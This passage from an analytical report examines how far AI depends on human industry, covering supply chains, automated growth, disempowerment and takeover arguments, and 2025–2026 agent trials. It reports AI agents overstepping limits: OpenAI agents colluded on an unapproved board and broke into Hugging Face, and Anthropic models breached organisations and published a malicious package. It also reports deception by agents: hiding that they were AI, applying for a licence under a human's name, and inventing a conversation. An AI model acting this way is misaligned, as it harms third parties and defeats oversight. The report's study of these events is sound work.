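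The next link in the supply chain is the machines that make other machines. Binder expects machine tools to be in short supply at the start of any rush to automate. Lithography machines are already scarce, as the expected wait for Musk's Terafab shows.

Cotra said in June 2026 that AI companies' orders were already stretching the chipmaker TSMC and that it wasn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expected. Lee, who admitted that he didn't know the industry well, presumed that most routine work in chip factories was already automated and that people were there mainly to fix machines, often at night and with very specific knowledge.

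He also asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because much of the know-how is tacit. Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AIs on that know-how, because automating the work is profitable. She added that a very capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

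Her first reply seems the better one, since trial and error in a chip factory is slow and expensive. In Lee's scenario the experts vanish overnight, whereas a company that automates gradually still has its experts to teach the machines. But even gradual automation takes time. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AIs will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, so they can't improve faster than those cases arise.

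Chips also need electricity. In Binder's model, which uses US data, electricity generation takes about four years to double even after AI can do all human work and investment rises sharply, and two more years to double again. Growth is slow because power is already a large industry and expensive to expand. Cooling is easier to automate in part, because software can adjust pumps and fans, as DeepMind's system did for Google, but somebody still has to replace the pumps when they wear out.

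The same is true at every link, so repair is probably the last job for which AI will need people. It is harder to automate than the repetitive work of building identical machines, because machines break in different ways and in awkward places.

Cotra wanted somebody to map the whole chain and record what people and robots do at each step. She would ask how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and track that number over time. Until someone does this, estimates of how many people AI needs, including hers, will remain guesses.

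### Factories that build factories

Once robots can do every job in the chain, they can build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion*, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025, considers how fast industry could then grow. Binder worked out a figure in 2026.

Binder used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it put everything it made into making more. Binder treated robots as one more product and found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Even with the time it takes to build things included, output would double in well under two years.

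Today's economy grows much more slowly than an automated one would because it can't manufacture workers. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be pointless with nobody to staff them. Binder calculates that the automated economy would double every twenty months even if it reinvested only half its output and gave people the rest.

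He considered what would happen if some tasks could not be automated. If people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone freed from the other nineteen could do that one, and output could grow twenty-fold before workers ran short. With Lee's figure of 1%, it could grow a hundred-fold. The economy could therefore grow very fast while AI still needed people. An AI that wanted growth to continue would lose a great deal by getting rid of them, though one content with a much smaller economy might manage with a small fraction of today's workforce.

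Raw materials probably wouldn't stop the growth soon. The Forethought essay guesses that they won't be the bottleneck, because past shortages have led people to use less, find substitutes or mine more efficiently, and have never capped economic growth. Binder thinks cheap oil is the exception. He expects it to run out after output has grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. A reader of the Forethought essay thought doubling could physically take less than a year, since duckweed can double in a day or two, but nobody can build a solar panel that copies itself like a plant.

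Binder's calculation estimates how quickly AI could stop depending on people, but not when that process would begin. It starts from the point when AI can do whatever people can do at a competitive cost, and he thinks current systems are nowhere near that. It also assumes the cheap, durable robots that Lee doubts. Given those assumptions, it is good evidence that AI's dependence on people could end within years rather than generations.

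At first the boom might make people more valuable. Investors would compete for construction workers and machinery, and Binder thinks more people might go to work in factories during the boom. Workers who judged their prospects by their wages could easily conclude that AI needed them more than ever.

### Dependence that ends through ordinary business

Cotra expects companies to do most of this. AI companies are already trying to automate their own research, and she guesses that chip designers are doing the same wherever they can. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could start making the product itself. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology is ready. In this account, companies make AI independent of people because each step saves them money or gets them more chips. No AI needs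 to steal a factory or hide its intentions, as it would before a treacherous turn.

Lee was less sure that profit would lead companies to automate everything. He expected them to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire people for the rest, because that is cheaper than a robot that can do everything. This is plausible, and if he is right, the last few workers could keep their jobs for a long time. Anyone who then spent heavily to replace them would have a motive other than profit, such as independence from people, and others might notice.

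*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society in this way even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't work without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army.

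AI could remove these needs one at a time. A company that insists on human decisions loses customers to one that doesn't, and people stop learning skills they expect machines to take over. States funded by oil already tend to listen less to their citizens, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. If its police and soldiers were also machines, they wouldn't refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

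In the milder version, people stay rich but decide less and less. In the worse version, they can no longer afford what they need. If an AI company can earn 50 cents from a unit of electricity and a household can pay only 20 cents, the company gets the electricity without breaking any law, and each AI involved may be doing exactly what its owner asked.

This is a serious problem for the protection claim, and contract rights like those Salib and Goldstein proposed don't solve it, because a court that can make an AI pay for the electricity it buys still can't make it want anything that people sell. Taxing the AIs and sharing out the money would help for a time, but as Kulveit and colleagues point out, people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

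Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in accounts like this every feedback loop makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to respond to what they think is coming, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank, and he thinks major social conflict could break out before the most advanced AI arrives.

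The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it might fail. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. Binder adds that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and any country that allowed them would soon be far richer than its neighbours. Resistance would therefore have to be widespread. It would also have to come early, because strikes work only while the strikers' labour is still needed.

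*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that fully developed superintelligent AIs would have no practical use for people, so people's survival would depend on the AIs having at least a little goodwill. Such AIs would have no practical reason to cooperate with people, but no reason to exploit them either. Farm animals suffer because they are useful, and in Thompson's model an AI that needed human labour might keep people in something like slavery. One reader thought survival on these terms would be very fragile, because people would die out, quickly or slowly, if the AIs valued them slightly less than whatever else they could do with the same resources.

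## What AI agents have gained from existing systems, with and without permission, 2025 and 2026

Several companies gave AI agents money and let them buy the human help they needed. The trials were small and most lost money, but the agents resembled Hall's accountant, an AI that earns its living in the market. In 2026, other agents used strangers' computers without permission.

### A refrigerator and an hourly rate

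In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests what AI agents can safely do, put a language model in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. It was instructed to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

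Claudius couldn't restock the shop itself, so its instructions also let it hire Andon Labs staff to do so for an hourly fee. An AI that pays people for work it can't do is the simplest case of the cooperation claim. But the people it paid had also helped to set up the shop, and they played the part of its wholesaler without telling it. Claudius had nobody else to hire, though it once threatened to find another restocking service after a real Andon Labs employee corrected it for inventing a conversation with an employee who didn't exist.

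Claudius was fairly good at finding things to buy. When somebody asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It was much worse at selling things at a profit, and the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to bear the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and it offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they made up about 99% of its customers. Hall's accountant improves by spending its profits on new hardware, so an AI that ran its business like this would never start improving.

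The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes newer models, extra machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and far fewer weeks with a loss. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and could always see what it had paid for its stock. It also had to follow procedures, such as looking up a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Anthropic counted this among the most useful changes and compared such procedures to an institution's memory.

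That supports the capability claim, since accounts and checklists are know-how that businesses built up long before AI agents existed. Vinding would count them among the tools that make people intelligent. But the models also improved between the two phases, and the customers got tired of asking for discounts, so the results don't show how much the tools themselves helped.

Anthropic also divided the work among more agents. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, many of which made a profit, and this left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive, was much less useful. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius were the same model, so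 they had the same blind spots.

People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and a human checked every purchase because Claudius couldn't pay by itself. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids it. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

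The sums of money were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 for seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, or about $2,000 a machine, before costs. Still, by June 2026 the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson thought that people couldn't run the vending machines much better. He was talking about his own product, and *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial that went less smoothly. About 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent to buy items for a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the conference, though the goods arrived just in time.

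### A shop on a real street

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna, an agent running on a Claude model, $100,000 and a bank card to manage it. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna found contractors on Yelp to fit out the shop, advertised for staff on job sites, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers.

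These workers are better protected from an AI than the zinc producers in Thompson's model, because Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company also reads Luna's messages and has stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law.

Reports of how much the shop has lost don't agree:

| Source | Period | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Luna's own estimate, reported by Observer | Spring 2026 | Costs of about $14,300 a month, revenue of $6,000 to $8,000 |
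| Entrepreneur | First four months | Down $62,000 |
| etailment | First five months | Just over $60,000 of the $100,000 left, revenue of about $20,000, AI costs of about $20,000 |

Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* is based on a New York Times report, and etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) is based on two German outlets. One of them may have confused the money lost with the money left. Or the larger loss figure may include the AI bill that Andon Labs pays to Anthropic, since $40,000 and $20,000 add up to roughly that amount. Luna's own cost estimate, over five months and with revenue of $20,000, would give a loss of about $51,500, which is between the two figures.

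Whichever is right, the shop took in about $4,000 a month, a little over half its rent. The AI alone cost as much as customers spent, and the shop also had to buy its goods, so it would have lost money even with free premises and unpaid staff. Luna's high prices, such as $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25, can't have helped. But nobody gave a human manager the same lease and $100,000, and a person might not have made a profit there either.

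The company's café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, has the same problem. It took in about $1,068 in its first week, when people were curious about it. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November 2026 most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Mona had also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When it suggested using a high-speed oven, the staff pointed out that the eggs would explode. The staff's knowledge is the kind Vinding meant by tacit knowledge, though someone could easily have written it down.

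Luna approved every request from its staff for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop, and it responded to 27 late arrivals without giving a warning. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after it was reminded of the attendance policy. Luna had written that policy itself and forgotten it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). One employee told the New York Times that she had to "boss the boss" more than usual because Luna forgot things.

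This kindness seems to have come from training rather than trade. Petersson said that more ruthless models had made more profit in his company's tests, and Anthropic suspects that Claudius made bad deals because developers had trained the model to be helpful. If both are right, these agents were generous even though it reduced their profits, and a company that trained its agents only for profit would get less generous ones. The cooperation claim holds only if treating people well is profitable, and in these shops it mostly seems to have cost money.

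The agents were also sometimes dishonest. In some job interviews, Luna chose not to say that it was an AI because it expected that disclosing it would put off good applicants. Mona applied for an alcohol licence in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to give a human priority. These deceptions were small, and many human managers have done worse, but they show that an agent can keep trading with people while deceiving them when the truth would hinder its goals.

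### Renting a pair of hands

Andon Labs also asked Bengt, an agent in its own office, to get a gym assembled. The company's post *Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes how Bengt found a worker online, phoned him with instructions, watched him through a camera and paid him ten times the minimum wage. Bengt didn't mention that it was an AI or that it was watching. The worker had guessed from its voice that it was an AI, and he later told the company he had no complaints.

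This was a single job, and Bengt was spending its owner's money. Under comparative advantage, both sides can gain at a range of prices, and Bengt seems to have paid near the top of that range. An agent that had to support itself from its own earnings would have more reason to bargain, and could do so more easily if it had many workers to choose from.

In early 2026, a website called RentAHuman tried to create a market for such jobs. As The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* explains, people list their skills and location, an agent searches the list through an interface made for software, and the worker is paid in a digital currency once the job is done. One agent offered $100 to anybody who would hold a sign in a crowded place saying that an AI had paid them to do so. Other agents requested restaurant reviews or the collection of a package from a post office. The Decoder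 thought the site was probably a gimmick.

There are good reasons for doubt. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reports that some jobs drew several applicants and still went undone, and that people often seemed to be setting up the tasks that agents posted. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reports that the site then claimed more than 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents, or roughly a thousand workers for every agent.

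By December 2026 RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles, by its own count. A profile isn't a paid job, and the site also invites people to post tasks, so its growth is poor evidence of how many agents are hiring. The early numbers do suggest that agents had no trouble finding people willing to work for them. If there were a thousand sellers for each buyer, the sellers would have about as little bargaining power as the untrained workers with earpieces whom Cotra and Lee discussed, even if most of the advertised rates in early 2026 were around $50 an hour.

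### Agents that rely on other agents

Luna and Bengt needed people because they had no bodies. For work on a computer, an agent can turn to other agents instead. Two recent papers claim that agents can do more in such networks than alone.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests that general ability may first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which has it alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. To produce a report on a company's finances, for example, one agent might search for the documents, another extract the figures, a third run the calculations, and a fourth divide up the work and write the report. No agent needs to be able to do the whole job, much as nobody in Read's essay can make a pencil alone.

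In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas expect the next great increase in intelligence to look more like the growth of a city than the birth of a single enormous mind, with people and AIs working in mixed groups. As part of their evidence, they argue that a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 does better by working through something like a debate between several points of view, not only by thinking for longer.

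This is close to Vinding's position, with AI agents added to the society. But if one model can produce a whole debate by itself, it has less need for other people's criticism, which seems to weaken the case for outside partners.

Economic theory also gives a reason to expect modest gains from networks of identical agents. Two copies of the same model with the same tools have identical opportunity costs, so neither has a comparative advantage in anything. They can still save time by working in parallel, or gain from having different tools, data or permissions. That fits Project Vend, where an agent with its own tools for designing merchandise was useful, but a manager agent didn't help because it had the same weaknesses as the agent it managed.

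Neither paper assumes that AI's need for people will keep people safe. Tomašev and colleagues propose running agents in markets wholly or partly closed off from the human economy, with records of each agent's actions, a reputation system, and human oversight. They worry that testing agents one at a time could miss what a group can do. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas want institutions with checks and balances, modelled on organisations and markets, because training each AI to please its user won't be enough. Both proposals treat cooperation as something people have to build. So the capability claim can be true of a network while the people in it matter less and less, as Hall's community of AIs already roughly implied.

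### Thirty thousand agents in one laboratory

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its main research platform. Hall's fanciful case has the same number of AI copies, so the platform offers a rough test of his assumption that they would double the rate of improvement. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report Anthropic published when it launched the model that month, found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research.

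Both figures are Anthropic's own, and they are consistent because an agent is not equivalent to a human researcher. Hall defined his copies as able to do everything the scientists did, from choosing a question to noticing that an answer was wrong. Anthropic's number counts programs running at the same moment. One might be carrying out a difficult experiment, another might be searching a file for an error message, and a dozen more might be attempting the same fix so that someone can pick the best one.

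The number of agents also matters less than the share of the work they can take over. Suppose agents do part of a laboratory's research instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed.

| Share of the work that agents do | How much faster the whole goes |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for any laboratory. In the second row, the laboratory is twice as fast whether it has 30,000 agents or three million. If people have to spend a fifth of their old working time checking the agents' work, the laboratory is only about 1.4 times as fast. Agents also compete with experiments for the same chips. Hall's copies didn't face this limit because they could rent whatever they could afford on their salaries.

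The table also shows why the lack of a twofold speedup is weak evidence about the next few years. Research speeds up far more when agents go from doing 50% of the work to 90% than when they go from none to 50%. A laboratory could therefore see modest gains for a long time, then quickly see very large ones if agents learned to do the last parts of the job.

The AI companies themselves are a closer counterpart to Hall's other case, the lone accountant, and they behave as Hall said a sensible AI would. Anthropic sells its models' services and spends much of the money on computing. Luna's shop contributed a small part of that money, paying Anthropic about $20,000 in five months. OpenAI also sells its models' services, and it still relied on Broadcom and TSMC when it wanted its own chip.

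But people make that choice. Claude has no salary to spend on chips, and nobody knows what it would buy if it had one. The companies' behaviour is good evidence that an organisation built around AI gains from the existing system, but almost no evidence about whether an AI with its own goals would pay for what it used.

### Use without permission

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

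METR, where Cotra works, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

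This supports the worry in *Distributional AGI Safety* that a group can do things that tests of its individual members would miss. The agents cooperated with each other, sharing what they had found and working towards a common end, but they didn't cooperate with Hugging Face. About 500 of the agents didn't take part, perhaps because they kept to the rules or because they were working on something else.

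Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had breached three real organisations during hacking tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the company had set up the tests incorrectly. In one incident, 15 systems ran a malicious software package from Mythos 5 that was on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download other people's code. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

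PyPI is a good example of what Vinding meant by collective intelligence. Programmers save a lot of work by reusing code from strangers, which works only because most of those strangers are honest. An agent that uploads a harmful package is using this division of labour while damaging the trust that makes it possible. If that happened often enough, programmers would have to check or rewrite everything themselves, and agents that write software would lose too. But each agent would bear at most a tiny part of that loss, so the loss gives it very little reason to hold back.

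The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, counted 19 unsanctioned actions (steps the agent didn't have permission to take) in 122 test runs. They all occurred in 10 of the runs, so about 8% of runs had at least one. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could easily be as low as 5% or as high as 14%. The rate also can't be applied directly to agents in ordinary use, where the tasks and supervision are different. But even at a much lower rate of one in a thousand, a company with 30,000 agents would have 30 doing something nobody had allowed.

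The cases differ in who had agreed to what:

| Case | What the agents used | Whose it was | Had the owner agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | A shop, suppliers and paid labour | Anthropic, Andon Labs and outside firms | Yes |
| Andon Market | Premises, contractors and employees | A landlord, Andon Labs and people who took the jobs | Yes, though some applicants didn't know the interviewer was an AI |
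| OpenAI's hacking test | A website's computer systems | Hugging Face | No |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | Computer systems and a public code library | Three organisations, and the users of the library | No |

Every agent in the table relied on the existing technological system to about the same degree. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed chips, electricity and networks as much as Claudius did, and they also needed Hugging Face to exist. They gained from the system without cooperating with the people who owned the part they attacked. Depending on human industry as a whole gives an agent a reason not to destroy it, but little reason to leave one company's servers alone. The capability claim can therefore be true of an agent even if the cooperation claim doesn't apply to it.

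The reports don't show that these agents weighed theft against trade, as the AI in Thompson's model does. None describes an agent that had money, could have bought what it wanted, and broke in because that was cheaper. People had told the agents in these tests to hack something. Some agents may have treated a real organisation as part of the exercise, and in Anthropic's case the faulty set-up made that mistake easier. The reports also give no sign that the agents were gathering resources for some later purpose of their own. The attack on Hugging Face looks more like Bostrom's example of the AI that pleases its sponsor by the wrong method, because the agents pursued a goal somebody had set in a way that nobody wanted.

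The threat of punishment had little effect here either. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs property, partly so that they have something to lose. The agents of 2026 owned nothing, and any fine or lawsuit would fall on OpenAI or Anthropic. That gives the companies a strong reason to supervise their agents better, but it affects an agent only through changes its developer makes to its training, permissions or instructions.

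The shops and the hacking tests don't show agents making a strategic choice between trade and theft, because neither put the two options side by side. Luna had a bank card, $100,000 and an owner who read its messages, so buying things was by far the easiest way to get them. A better test would give an agent money and a task, let it come across something useful that it could either buy or take, and hide that anyone was watching. The result would still depend on how the agent's developers had trained it.
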